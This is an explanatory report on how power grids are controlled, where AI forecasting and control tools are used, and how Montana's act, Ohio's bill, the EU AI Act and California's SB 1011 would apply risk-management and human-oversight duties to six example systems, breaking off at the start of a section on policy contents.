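# Risk management and human oversight duties for AI that controls power grids and other critical infrastructure

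## How a power grid is controlled and where AI comes in

Critical infrastructure means facilities whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy, such as power, gas and water supply. Companies have run these facilities with computers for decades, and some now also use artificial intelligence (AI), which here mostly means software that has learned from past data to forecast, recommend or control. Lawmakers and agencies have begun to write duties for this use, including in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025. Between them, such rules and proposals call for human oversight, a risk management policy, and sometimes the ability to run the facility without the AI. A risk management policy is a written account of what could go wrong with the AI system, how staff test and watch it, and who acts when it fails.

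How much a human oversight duty can achieve depends a good deal on the speed of the equipment. A person can check a recommendation that arrives half an hour before anyone has to act on it, but not a command that takes effect within a second. The electric grid uses both, and its engineers decided long before machine learning which actions should wait for a person.

### Balance and frequency

A grid connects power stations to customers through high-voltage transmission lines and, closer to homes and shops, lower-voltage distribution lines. The wires store almost no energy. Batteries and pumped-water reservoirs do, but they too must feed power in at the moment somebody uses it. Production must therefore equal consumption plus losses in the wires at every moment. Customers switch things on without notice, so production mostly has to adjust to consumption.

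Most large generators have heavy rotors that turn in step with the alternating current, which completes 60 cycles a second (60 hertz, or Hz) in North America and 50 in Europe. When customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the rotors' energy of motion at first makes up the difference, so the rotors slow down and the frequency drops. A surplus speeds up the rotors and raises the frequency. All the generators in a connected region share very nearly the same frequency, so an engineer in one state can tell from a drop in frequency that a power station in another has just failed.

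A short formula gives the speed of the drop in the first moments:

rate of change of frequency = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the shortfall in power and S the combined rating of the running generators. H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the rotors could supply their full rated power using only the energy stored in their motion. Suppose generators rated at 50,000 megawatts (MW) are running, H is 4 seconds, and the grid suddenly loses 1,500 MW, roughly the output of one very large nuclear unit. The frequency begins to fall at 60 × 1,500 / (2 × 4 × 50,000), or about 0.23 Hz per second. If nothing else responded, it would pass 59.5 Hz in a little over two seconds. Somewhere near that level (the setting varies between regions), automatic devices start to cut off blocks of customers to keep power on for the rest. If the frequency keeps falling,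 power stations disconnect to protect their turbines, the shortage deepens, and the whole grid can black out. Wind farms, solar farms and batteries have no rotor turning in step with the grid, so H tends to fall as their share rises, although engineers can program some of them to imitate the effect of inertia.

Frequency shows whether total supply matches total demand, but not whether any line is overloaded. A line that carries too much current heats up, stretches and sags, sometimes into a tree. When it disconnects, its current shifts immediately onto neighbouring lines, which may then overload too. A grid can be at exactly 60 Hz a few minutes before such a collapse, so grid companies also measure the flow and voltage on each important line.

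### What a control room does

These measurements go to control rooms. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States has about 140 primary and backup transmission control centres, which process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds. One of the larger ones belongs to ERCOT, the company that manages about 90 percent of the electric load in Texas. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the company serves more than 27 million customers and handles about 1,250 generating units with a combined capacity of 142.6 gigawatts.

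Hardware and software that monitor or move physical equipment are called operational technology, to distinguish them from office computing. The main system in a control room collects readings and sends commands back to switches and power stations. Other programs interpret the readings. A state estimator finds the set of flows and voltages that best fits thousands of slightly inconsistent measurements. Contingency analysis then simulates the loss of each major line or generator in turn and flags any loss that would overload other equipment.

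The control room operator, the trained person on shift who watches the grid and can order changes to it, works largely from that list. If the simulated loss of line A would overload line B, the operator has to act while A is still in service, for example by ordering one power station to produce less and another more. Much of the job is preventing problems in this way. The rest is coordinating repairs, talking to neighbouring control rooms and dealing with failures as they happen.

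### From milliseconds to days

Protective relays are the fastest controls on a grid. A relay measures current and voltage at one line or machine and opens a circuit breaker when the readings match the pattern of a fault, usually within about a tenth of a second. It acts without human approval because a short circuit would destroy equipment, and perhaps kill someone, long before an operator had read the alarm. Engineers use their judgement months earlier, when they calculate and test the relay's settings, and afterwards, when they study what happened. The arrangement is old and mostly trusted, though relays do sometimes act wrongly. *Reliability Compliance Update* (Mali, 2026), a briefing for the grid company PJM, listed an October 2026 workshop on the subject, the fourth in an annual series.

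Over the next several seconds, power stations restore the balance. Each participating generator has a governor, a controller that raises output as frequency falls. With a typical setting, the governor would raise output by the plant's full capacity if frequency fell by 5 percent (3 Hz), so a drop of 0.1 Hz raises output by about 3.3 percent of capacity. If every plant on the 50,000 MW grid responded this way and had enough spare capacity, the loss of 1,500 MW would leave frequency about 0.09 Hz low. In practice, many plants are already at full output, so the frequency settles lower.

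Governors stop the fall but do not bring frequency back to 60 Hz. For that, grid companies use automatic generation control, a central program that sends new output targets to selected power stations and batteries every few seconds. It works from a quantity called area control error, or ACE. Leaving out a small correction for faulty meters,

ACE = (actual exports − scheduled exports) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

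where B, a negative number, expresses in megawatts per 0.1 Hz how strongly the area should help when frequency strays. Suppose B is −500, exports are exactly on schedule and frequency stands at 59.98 Hz. ACE is then −100 MW, and the program raises output by about that much. The program repeats the calculation thousands of times a day without asking anyone. An operator can suspend it and give orders by telephone, but does not sign off each pulse.

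Recent events have shown how little a person can do at this speed. In May 2026 NERC, the body that sets North American reliability standards, issued an urgent alert about data centres and similar computing sites. It had seen large drops in these sites' demand and strong power oscillations, all within seconds. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) described the problem as "leaving little or no room for real-time responses". The alert set out seven actions for grid companies in areas such as modelling, commissioning, protection and control, most of them to be taken before the next event.

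Operators play a larger part in decisions made over minutes, though much of this work is also automated. About every five minutes, dispatch software calculates the cheapest combination of power stations that meets demand without overloading a line, and sets a new output target for each station. Some grid companies require an operator to approve each solution before it goes out, and others don't. Switching is less automated. To take a line out of service for repair, an operator prepares a switching order, which is a numbered sequence of steps: open the breaker at one end, then the breaker at the other, confirm that no current flows, open the isolating switches, connect the line to earth, and attach warning tags. The sequence matters because opening an isolating switch under load can create an electric arc through the air, and returning a line to service too early can electrocute the crew.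 The operator gives orders, and the worker in the field repeats them back before carrying them out.

Planning takes hours to days. Staff forecast demand, wind and sunshine, decide which slow-starting power stations to warm up for tomorrow, and schedule maintenance so that two important lines are not out of service at the same time. They have time for meetings and second opinions. A planning error causes harm later, for example when too few power stations are running on a hot evening.

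Grids have long run relays, governors, automatic generation control and part of dispatch without a person approving each action. An AI system that acted without such approval would continue that practice, but engineers would arrive at its behaviour in a new way. An engineer can write a governor's rule on one line and check it against every possible frequency, whereas a learned model may have millions of internal numbers that no one chose individually, and tests can cover only a sample of the situations it will meet.

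### What AI does in grid operation

Most of the AI in service on power grids makes forecasts. In August 2025, ERCOT was using two machine-learning tools. One predicts how much energy is left in the grid's batteries, both in total and for each battery, and the other predicts the consumption of large customers whose demand is flexible. Both update every hour and forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. The method is fairly simple. It averages the predictions of seven conventional models and adds a neural network as another source in some kinds of extreme weather. Staff see the results in a web tool, and neither program sends commands to power stations or batteries.

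A second ERCOT project was still in development at that date. It looks for abnormal prices in the real-time market and traces them to their cause, which is usually bad input data to the dispatch software. ERCOT's existing method relied on hand-written rules, and some faults could go unnoticed for more than six months, even though the dispatch software used no machine learning and people were formally in charge.

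Evidence on other countries comes from a survey by CIGRE, an international association of power engineers. Between late 2022 and early 2023, its working group asked 109 participants, including 58 system operators, in 26 countries about AI they used or were considering. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* then selected five applications for their maturity and the industry's interest in them: forecasting of renewable energy, assessment of whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance, alarm management and reporting, visual inspection of equipment, and management of congested lines. Because the survey included planned uses and its answers are more than three years old, the list is better evidence of where grid companies saw promise than of what they run today.

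Alarm handling shows why grid operators are interested in AI. One storm can set off hundreds of alarms in a few minutes, most of them caused by two or three faults that control room staff have to identify. A program that groups the alarms and names a probable cause saves staff time. It also steers their attention, so a wrong guess may lead them to miss the alarm that mattered.

Machine learning may also help contingency analysis by speeding up calculations. ERCOT's program for finding a safe and economical pattern of generation takes so long to run that staff have to limit how many situations they study in real time. ERCOT suggests that a learned model could let them study more, but lists this as a potential use and calls its assessment of such uses preliminary.

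In these documents, assistants built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, appear mainly in research and proposals. The US government's National Renewable Energy Laboratory developed one called eGridGPT, which Choi and colleagues present together with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid. They see uses in decision support and in matching alarms to possible actions, and they call for rigorous testing and human oversight. ERCOT proposes that a language model might read grid data and recommend emergency measures, including load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting some customers to keep the power on for the rest. In the same document, from August 2025, it warns that training data from the power industry is scarce, safety guardrails are missing and the models fit poorly with physical principles. August 2025 is a long time ago for this technology, but a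 more capable model would still need to be shown to work on the particular grid where it is used.

A learned model would be performing closed-loop control if it operated grid equipment by itself and received measurements of the results as new input. ERCOT reports no such system among its current uses, but its list of possible uses includes frequency control and battery management by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, filed with the US Department of Energy in April 2024, also named voltage control and load frequency control as areas that AI "could potentially enhance". NERC suggested that AI might even adjust the settings of protective relays as conditions change, which would bring a learned model into the fastest layer of grid control. NERC called its list of operational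 uses preliminary and acknowledged drawing on public material that included some AI-generated text, so the list should not carry much weight as a forecast.

The systems in service at ERCOT inform people but do not control equipment. This offers some protection, but less than it may seem, because an inaccurate forecast can still cause a shortage if staff use it to decide how many power stations to start the next day. If a grid company feeds the forecast directly into its dispatch software, the forecast figure may reach the power stations before anyone has looked at it.

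### Rules that apply whatever the technology

Grid companies in the United States answer for reliability to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a government agency, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a not-for-profit organisation that FERC certified in 2006 under section 215 of the Federal Power Act. NERC writes reliability standards and FERC decides whether to approve them. Approved standards are mandatory, and either body can enforce them. Six regional organisations do much of the auditing. In its 2024 filing, NERC counted more than 100 standards and over 1,800 registered companies. Canadian provinces adopt the same standards on their own timetables.

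NERC's standards cover what the statute calls the Bulk-Power System, meaning the interconnected transmission network and the generation needed to keep it reliable. They exclude local distribution, so they mostly would not apply if a city utility let an AI system control the lines under its streets.

NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* standard (PER-003-2) reserves the real-time positions that control the transmission grid for operators who hold a NERC certificate. Its *Operations Personnel Training* standard (PER-005-2) requires their employers to build a systematic training programme. Software cannot hold the certificate, so a grid company could not fill one of these positions with an AI system. Neither standard prevents a certified operator from supervising a great deal of automation.

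Other standards cover the authority to act. Under TOP-001, a transmission operator must keep its area reliable by acting itself or instructing others, who must comply unless doing so is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal limits. IESO's *Standards Roadmap Milestone July 2026* (2026), from Ontario's grid operator, dates the sixth version, TOP-001-6, from April 2024 in that province. IRO-001-4, which NBEUB's *Reliability Standards* lists among the standards adopted in New Brunswick, places a similar duty on reliability coordinators, who oversee several grid companies and have final authority. EOP-011, on emergencies, requires plans that include load shedding on an operator's order. Together, the standards allow someone in the control room to take a step as serious as cutting power to a hospital's neighbourhood without first calling a manager.

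Other standards cover failures of the control room's own tools. TOP-010 requires transmission operators to deal with poor data and poor analysis, and to have a separate check that raises a warning if the alarm program stops working. An alarm program failed unnoticed before the North American blackout of 2003. EOP-008-2 requires a company to have a plan for operating from elsewhere if it loses a whole control centre, and to complete the move within two hours. FERC approved it together with EOP-005-3, which covers restarting a grid after a blackout. Grid companies already rehearse these procedures, which offer a model for anyone drafting a duty to keep infrastructure running without its AI.

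The standards for frequency and balance mainly set required results. NERC's *Reliability Standard Audit Worksheets (RSAWs)* provide checklists for standards including BAL-001-2, on control performance, and BAL-003-2, on frequency response. Under BAL-001-2, a company's area control error (ACE) may not stay beyond a calculated limit for more than 30 minutes in a row. The company can choose how to meet that limit, whether with a formula from the 1970s or a neural network.

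The most detailed rules are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which cover cybersecurity. FERC (2026) approved revised versions of eleven of them in March 2026, in Order No. 919, mainly so that grid companies could use virtual machines, which are software copies of computers that share one physical machine. The revised standards cover staff access (CIP-004-8), recovery plans (CIP-009-7.1), configuration changes (CIP-010-5) and the supply chain (CIP-013-3), among other things. Texas RE, the regional body for Texas, lists July 2028 as the date the revised set starts to apply, with the newer CIP-002-8 replacing CIP-002-7. Companies must follow the older versions until then.

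These rules can apply to an AI system without mentioning AI. A model that runs on a control centre's protected network is subject to them like any other software there. The company would have to manage a vendor's update to the model as a change, and the vendor would be part of the supply chain. The rules can also keep some AI out of these systems. ERCOT lists limited access to cloud computing among its obstacles because NERC's definitions may need revision before protected grid systems can run in the cloud, where companies usually rent the computing power that large models need.

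Proposed standards have begun to mention AI by name, but as a user of electricity. Data centres have grown quickly, and in a July order on large computing loads, FERC (2026) cited a NERC assessment that demand was rising faster than at any time in two decades. NERC then drafted three standards, CLO-001 to CLO-003, for what it calls computational loads. Mali quotes the accompanying definition of a computational load site, which includes buildings that mainly house equipment for "artificial intelligence training, deployment, and delivery". Owners would have to share data with grid companies, respond to operating instructions and coordinate their protective equipment. In October, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) gave the proposed thresholds as 50 MW of demand and a connection at 100 kilovolts or more. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational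 Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reported that NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November.

All this concerns the electricity that AI consumes. In 2024 NERC published a non-binding white paper with advice on using AI to run the grid. The binding duties described above apply to people, plans and results, so they would still apply if a learned model replaced a conventional program. But they do not specify how much testing a learned model needs before it may operate equipment, or how to recognise conditions unlike those in its training data. The strongest case for the new laws on AI in critical infrastructure is that they could fill these gaps.

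### Two invented examples

Two imaginary AI systems, one fast and one slow, illustrate what an oversight duty would mean in a control room. Both belong to a grid company that serves 50,000 MW of demand. In AI law, the company is the deployer (the organisation that uses an AI system), and the software firms that built the models are the developers.

The battery controller is a learned model that manages 1,500 MW of batteries, equal to 3 percent of demand. Every four seconds, it reads the frequency, the ACE and the charge left in each battery, then sends each battery a new set point, which is an order to charge or discharge at a given rate. An operator could not individually approve 900 rounds of orders an hour, or 10,800 in a twelve-hour shift. Operators already don't approve the individual pulses of automatic generation control.

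The model's worst mistake would be a sudden one, such as ordering all the batteries to charge at full power while they are discharging at full power. The grid would lose 1,500 MW of supply and gain 1,500 MW of demand, a swing of 3,000 MW. With the same inertia as before, frequency would start to fall at 0.45 Hz per second and, if nothing else responded, would pass 59.5 Hz after about 1.1 seconds, well before the next set of orders. Governors would slow the fall, but grid companies normally size their emergency reserve to cover the single worst loss they plan for. If that is one 1,500 MW power station on this grid, the swing would be twice the reserve. The model could also fail slowly, by running the batteries down through the afternoon so that they are empty at the evening peak, but an operator would then have hours to notice.

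The switching assistant is a language model that drafts switching orders. When a maintenance crew asks to have a line out of service from eight in the morning, the assistant reads the request, the network diagram and the company's procedures, then writes the numbered steps. The operator accepts or rejects the draft, and no switch moves until the operator accepts it. The operator has minutes, sometimes hours, to compare each step with the diagram and run a contingency analysis on the grid as it will look with the line out.

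A bad draft might name the wrong one of two parallel lines, or leave out the step that connects the line to earth, and it would probably look as tidy as a good one. The operator has the time, training and authority to catch the error, but the crew's safety depends on the operator reading every step, even after two hundred correct drafts in a row.

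## Which AI systems the duties cover

Whether an AI law applies to a grid company's system usually depends on the facility, the technology, and the technology's role in running the facility. Legislatures have defined the scope of their laws quite differently, and a few words in a definition can determine whether a law covers a model that could black out a region.

Four laws and bills show the range of systems covered. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) mainly limits state restrictions on computing, but it also requires a risk management policy for some AI-controlled infrastructure. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* is a bill on the same model, and a House committee reported an amended version during the 2025–2026 session. The EU AI Act classifies some AI systems used in infrastructure as "high-risk", though the rules for these systems do not apply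 yet. California's Senate Bill 1011 (SB 1011), as Senator McNerney introduced it in February 2026, would have required human approval for many automated decisions at gas and electric utilities.

### Which facilities count

Montana's act and Ohio's bill take their lists of facilities from older statutes, Montana's from the part of state law on minerals, oil and gas, and Ohio's from the criminal trespass statute. Borrowing saves work and keeps state law consistent. But a trespass law lists places to protect from intruders, which are not always where software can do the most harm. For example, one program may charge and discharge 50,000 home batteries, which together could match the output of a mid-sized power station, but those homes are unlikely to be on such a list.

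The critical infrastructure sectors named in the EU AI Act are the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water; road traffic; and critical digital infrastructure such as data centres. *Risk levels of AI systems*, by Austria's telecoms regulator RTR, traces the Act's meaning of critical infrastructure to the EU's 2022 Critical Entities Resilience Directive, under which each member state designates the companies it regards as critical. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), the European Commission interprets this link to mean that an AI system in these sectors is high-risk only if a designated company uses it. The relevant electricity services include generation, transmission, distribution, storage and the pooling of many small suppliers or consumers, so the home batteries could count if a member state had designated the company that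 manages them. Oil pipelines, hydrogen and the specifically nuclear parts of nuclear power stations do not count.

A developer has to classify its system before selling it, but the classification depends on whether the customer has been designated, which the customer need not disclose to suppliers. The Commission says that developers can build to the high-risk standard whoever the customer is, and that a designated company can demand compliance in its purchase contract without giving the reason. The law firm McCann FitzGerald notes in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) that the same system falls outside the high-risk rules if the company using it is not designated.

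SB 1011 went by type of company. It covered electrical and gas utilities, whether investors or the public owned them, and left out waterworks.

None of the four texts sets a minimum size for the AI system itself. The EU test takes some account of size, because member states consider how many people depend on a company when they designate it. The UK government's cybersecurity document *Scoping guidance for the load control subsector* refers to a more direct test, a threshold of 300 megawatts (MW) for designating companies that control electricity demand. This kind of threshold is easy to check and would exempt the owner of one small battery, but several systems just below it could together be as dangerous as one above it.

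### The recloser problem

Montana's act defines an AI system as one based on machine learning that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment. Ohio's bill has a similar definition but also covers systems based on "similar technologies". The EU definition also requires inference but not machine learning. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the AI Act in July, lists expert systems and programs based on search and optimisation among the types of AI that certification bodies may have to assess.

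SB 1011 covered any "automated decision system", whether or not it learned or made inferences. *Utility Infrastructure AI Safety, Oversight, and Workforce Protection Act* (2026), the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' analysis of the bill, describes such a system in its opening summary as a computational process that issues a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, to assist or replace a person's discretionary decision, and that materially affects people. A system was high-risk if it performed any of a long list of functions, including issuing or ranking operational actions such as switching and fault isolation, ranking decisions to cut power for wildfire safety, changing set points, and editing the maps and equipment records that engineers work from. The bill excluded spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software, access-management tools, calculators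 and databases, nearly all of which are office computing tools.

The committee found that the high-risk definition would cover equipment that utilities have used for many years, such as the automatic recloser, a switch that detects faults on a power line. Most faults on overhead lines are brief. A branch brushes the wire or lightning strikes, and the electric arc goes out once the current stops. A recloser opens the circuit in a fraction of a second, waits, and closes it again, so customers notice little more than a flicker if the fault has gone. If the fault persists after a few attempts, the recloser stays open until a crew arrives. A utility may turn reclosing off in dry, windy weather because each attempt can throw sparks into the grass.

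The definition also covered automatic gas shut-off valves, which close when a change in pipeline pressure suggests a rupture or when seismic sensors detect an earthquake. It also covered SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the main system in a control room. California utilities also depend on SCADA to trade power in the Energy Imbalance Market, a western market that balances supply and demand in real time. Wildfire models were a fourth example, some of which do use machine learning.

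The bill required a person to approve each output of a high-risk system, and required an 18-month trial before the utility could rely on the system. The committee noted that the bill did not make clear whether these rules applied to equipment already in operation. If they did, a recloser would have needed a person's approval to restore power, which would defeat its purpose, and a gas valve would have needed approval to close after an earthquake. The California Municipal Utilities Association, which opposed the bill, called it a "de-facto ban" on automated decision systems at publicly owned utilities.

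A utility might have argued for a narrower reading that excluded reclosers. No person decides whether to reclose a line in the half second after a fault, so a recloser arguably does not replace anyone's discretionary decision. But the bill's list included fault isolation, and few companies would want to test the argument with a regulator after an accident. McNerney justified the bill by pointing to AI that "can hallucinate", or produce confident falsehoods. A recloser can fail, but it does not hallucinate, because it measures current and follows a setting.

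The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications suggested using California law's existing definition of an artificial intelligence model, which is based on inference. That definition would probably exclude the recloser and the valve. It is less clear whether it would exclude other grid software, such as a state estimator, which also infers its results from measurements. Montana's requirement of machine learning is clearer, because it excludes a conventional state estimator.

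Clarity has a drawback here too, because a company could avoid Montana's duty altogether by writing the battery controller as a conventional program, even if that program could cause the same 3,000 MW swing. Distinguishing learned models from conventional programs is reasonable for testing duties, because a learned model is harder to check. The distinction is harder to defend for a duty to keep a manual fallback, because operators need one whatever kind of program has failed.

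### What counts as control

In Montana, the duty arises when a "critical" AI system controls a facility "in whole or in part". The phrase "in part" is broad enough to include a model that sets the output of one battery out of a hundred at a plant. However, a system is "critical" only if it makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in making one, and the act does not define "consequential decision".

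A court could read the phrase in its ordinary sense, as a decision with important consequences. An order to discharge 1,500 MW of batteries would then usually qualify, but it is less clear that each of the 900 small adjustments in an hour would. Or a court could look to other AI laws, where the phrase has a more specialised meaning. Colorado's AI law of 2024 used it for decisions about matters such as a person's job, loan, housing or medical care. On that reading, hardly any decision made in a control room would be consequential, and the infrastructure duty would cover almost nothing. A legislature is unlikely to have intended that, so the ordinary sense seems better, although it leaves unclear how large a decision must be to qualify.

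The act then excludes AI intended for narrow procedural tasks, for improving work that a person has already finished, for preparing an assessment, or for detecting patterns in earlier decisions. These exclusions closely follow Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act, which removes minor tasks from a fixed list of high-risk uses, so a company at least knows which use it is being exempted from. Montana's act has no such list. A load forecast may be a preparatory task, but the missing definition again makes it unclear what the forecast would be preparing for.

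Another exclusion covers technology that communicates in natural language to inform users, make recommendations, answer questions or generate other content, as long as an acceptable-use policy forbids unlawful content. This would exempt most chatbots and probably the switching assistant. The condition has little to do with electrical safety, since a policy against unlawful content does not make a language model better at sequencing the steps of a switching order. It is also unclear how the exclusion applies to language models that act as agents. If the assistant wrote an order and then sent the commands to the switches itself, a company could cite the exclusion to argue that the assistant is exempt, and a critic could cite the words "controlled in whole or in part" to argue that it is covered. Both arguments would have some support in the text.

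Ohio's bill covers any AI system that controls a critical infrastructure facility in whole or in part, with no separate "critical" category. It exempts systems capable only of non-executive tasks that are procedural or preparatory. Because the exemption depends on what a system can do, the switching assistant is exempt while it can only write drafts. If an update allowed it to operate switches, it would lose the exemption even if the company never used the new feature. This test is stricter than Montana's, which is based on the system's intended use. It is probably also easier to check, since an engineer can look at which commands the software has permission to send.

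The Ohio bill also exempts systems that can only carry out decisions a person has already made. This exemption makes sense only if the person has chosen the particular action, as when an operator approves a switching order and software executes its steps. The battery controller is a less clear case, because it follows managers' general decision that frequency should stay near 60 hertz. Almost every automatic control follows some general instruction from a person, so counting such instructions as decisions would exempt nearly all of them.

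### Safety components in the EU

The EU test for infrastructure is whether the developer intends the AI system as a "safety component" in managing and operating the infrastructure, not whether the system controls it. The term comes from product safety law, where a typical example is a sensor that stops a machine when a hand comes too close.

A component is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that the second test can cover systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

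The original Act contained both tests, and the Digital Omnibus clarified them. The Omnibus excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation, convenience and similar aims. A system whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies, even if its developer calls it an optimiser.

For infrastructure, the Commission's draft guidelines are narrower than this. They would cover a system only if it performs one of six safety functions: detecting dangerous situations, detecting the need for maintenance, preventing harm, limiting harm, reducing its consequences, or supervising another safety system. The system generally has to protect the infrastructure's physical integrity directly, and the classification should take into account any independent backup that could prevent the harm. The six functions do not include dangerous failure as a separate ground.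 The Commission published the draft about seven weeks before the EU adopted the Omnibus, so it may still align the two.

Recital 55, an older passage in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it, or protect people and property, but "which are not necessary in order for the system to function". That description fits a fire alarm but not a learned model that the plant needs in order to run. Taken literally, the recital would make an AI system harder to classify as a safety component the more the facility depended on it. A recital cannot override the Act's articles, but it influences how regulators read them.

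The European Commission's examples, which its help page *Critical Infrastructure* repeats in short form, also don't clearly separate high-risk systems from others. Demand forecasts are not high-risk. Neither are forecasts of grid imbalances, because the Commission sees no direct link between the forecast and the harm, though it acknowledges that a bad forecast could affect grid stability. Software that looks for anomalies in grid data is high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability, but not when it flags anomalies for an operator to check, and a control room could easily describe the same program either way.

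The European Commission also treats human involvement unevenly. It states that a developer cannot take a system out of the high-risk class merely by adding a human, since human oversight is one of the duties that come with the class. Yet it places a program that warns of coming outages outside the class, partly because the program does not act by itself and the operator chooses what to do. The operator's role therefore seems to count at least as evidence that the software has no direct safety function.

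Eurelectric, the European electricity industry's association, had asked for a definition limited to AI that directly affects safety components, excluding supporting algorithms. The draft guidelines come close to that definition, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, and the European Commission's help page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still described the guidelines as a draft in early September.

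The high-risk rules for infrastructure were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus (Regulation 2026/1744) postponed them to 2 December 2027. One reason, according to the law firm Cooley, was that the technical standards developers need to show compliance were not ready. The regulation also cites delays in setting up national authorities and certification.

The 16-month delay also affects which systems are covered, because a system already on the market or in service on the new date stays outside the rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may affect municipal waterworks. Cooley reads the exemption as applying to a type and model, so a developer could keep selling an unchanged product after the deadline. If the grid company installed its battery controller in November 2027,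 it could run it for years without having to meet the high-risk duties. A company that retrained the model every month would have to judge when the model's design had changed significantly.

### Six systems under the four texts

Six systems show how much these differences matter. The recloser is conventional. The load forecaster is a learned model that staff use to predict demand when they plan the next day. The battery controller and the switching assistant are the invented examples from the previous section.

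The remaining two systems are a chemical doser and a wildfire shut-off model. The doser is a learned model that adjusts the chlorine at a waterworks as the quality of the incoming water changes. Too little chlorine lets bacteria survive, and too much can make people ill. The wildfire model uses wind, humidity and the state of the vegetation to score each power line's risk of starting a fire in the coming hours. It recommends which lines to switch off, and a manager decides.

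The table assumes that each facility is on the relevant state list and that, in the EU, a member state has designated the company as critical. Several answers are judgements about unsettled wording.

| System | Montana act | Ohio bill | EU AI Act (high-risk class) | SB 1011 as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recloser | No: no machine learning | No: no machine learning | Very probably no: it follows fixed settings | Yes, high-risk: it isolates faults |
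| Load forecaster | Probably no: preparatory task | Probably no: preparatory task | No, under the draft guidelines | Probably covered, but high-risk only if it feeds operational actions |
| Battery controller | Probably yes, if its orders are "consequential" | Yes: it acts by itself | Disputed: failure is dangerous, but the draft excludes optimisation | Yes, high-risk: it changes set points |
| Switching assistant | Probably no: natural-language exclusion | Probably no: it only drafts | Disputed: it assists, but errors can kill | Yes, high-risk: it drafts switching actions |
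| Chemical doser | Probably yes, if its orders are "consequential" | Yes: it acts by itself | Probably yes: it protects health | No: waterworks not covered |
| Wildfire shut-off model | Unclear: it influences a major decision but may be "preparatory" | Probably no, unless it can switch lines off | Probably yes: its purpose is to prevent harm | Yes, high-risk: it ranks lines to switch off |

The battery controller is the hardest case under EU law. The amended Act should cover it because its worst mistake would exceed the grid's emergency reserve and could endanger people who depend on electricity for medical equipment or heat. Its developer, however, might describe it as a way to earn money by keeping frequency steady at the lowest cost, which sounds like optimisation. A company relying on the draft guidelines could also argue that automatic load shedding would protect the grid independently,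 but some of the customers who lose power that way may be the people at risk. The argument works only if the law gives priority to the physical integrity of the grid over those customers, and the amended definition refers to the health and safety of persons.

The same question arises at the waterworks. A chlorine overdose can poison people without damaging any pipes, so the doser fits awkwardly with the draft's emphasis on physical integrity. But the Commission lists a model that predicts sewage overflow affecting drinking water as high-risk, and the danger there is also contamination. That example and the doser's obvious health purpose make the doser a likely safety component. Under the draft, an independent chlorine sensor that can stop the pump might change that answer. It would be odd if the sensor changed it completely, because the sensor can also fail and stopping the pump leaves the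 water without any disinfectant.

The closest comparison for the switching assistant is a real-time translation tool that helps traffic control centres and drivers understand one another. The European Commission classes such a tool as high-risk because clear communication contributes to safety. A repair crew's safety similarly depends on a clear switching order. But the operator reviews every draft, and both the Omnibus and the draft guidelines tend to exclude tools that merely assist. The company might also claim the Article 6(3) filter for preparatory tasks, though Cooley points out that a developer who relies on the filter must still register the system in an EU database.

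If the grid company builds the assistant from a general-purpose language model, legal responsibility can depend on how the developer presented that model. In the draft's section on general principles, the European Commission warns that if a developer presents a model as suitable for almost any use without consistently excluding high-risk ones, the model itself may count as high-risk. If the developer has clearly excluded high-risk uses, a grid company that adapts the model for such a use can take on the developer's legal obligations. Those are heavier than a deployer's, and a utility that thinks of itself as a customer may not expect them.

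The wildfire model shows where the Ohio bill covers too little. Its score can largely determine which towns lose power on a windy night and which lines stay live in dry grass. A manager makes the final decision, but may have 200 lines to consider and no other estimate of the danger. As long as the model cannot open a switch, the company can call its work preparatory and does not need a risk management policy for it. Montana's wording is somewhat better because it recognizes that an AI system can be a "substantial factor" in a decision that a person makes, but the act weakens this by excluding preparatory tasks.

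SB 1011 had the opposite fault, because its loose definition of the technology brought in the recloser. It did cover every advisory system in the table that could seriously hurt someone, including the wildfire model and the switching assistant. Replacing the definition would have fixed much of the problem without changing the list of high-risk tasks. That list was probably the best-informed part of the bill, since it named set points, valve positions, alarms and interlocks, which an operator would worry about.

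How much an overbroad definition matters also depends on the duty it triggers. If Montana's definition accidentally covered reclosers, a utility would have to write some extra pages about devices it already understands. Under SB 1011, the utility would have needed a person to approve each recloser's actions in advance. A legislature that requires only a written policy can therefore reasonably set a wide scope that includes forecasting and other advisory models. If it requires approval before action, it needs to limit the scope to systems that act slowly enough for a person to approve what they do.

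## What a risk management policy has to contain

A written policy is the least demanding duty that lawmakers have attached to AI in critical infrastructure, and it is all that Montana's act and Ohio's bill require of a company whose AI runs a power station. Such a policy can change how a control room works, for example by limiting the commands a model may issue, or it can go unread. Its effect depends mostly on whether it commits the company to anything that someone could check.

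### Policy, safety case, cybersecurity plan, impact assessment

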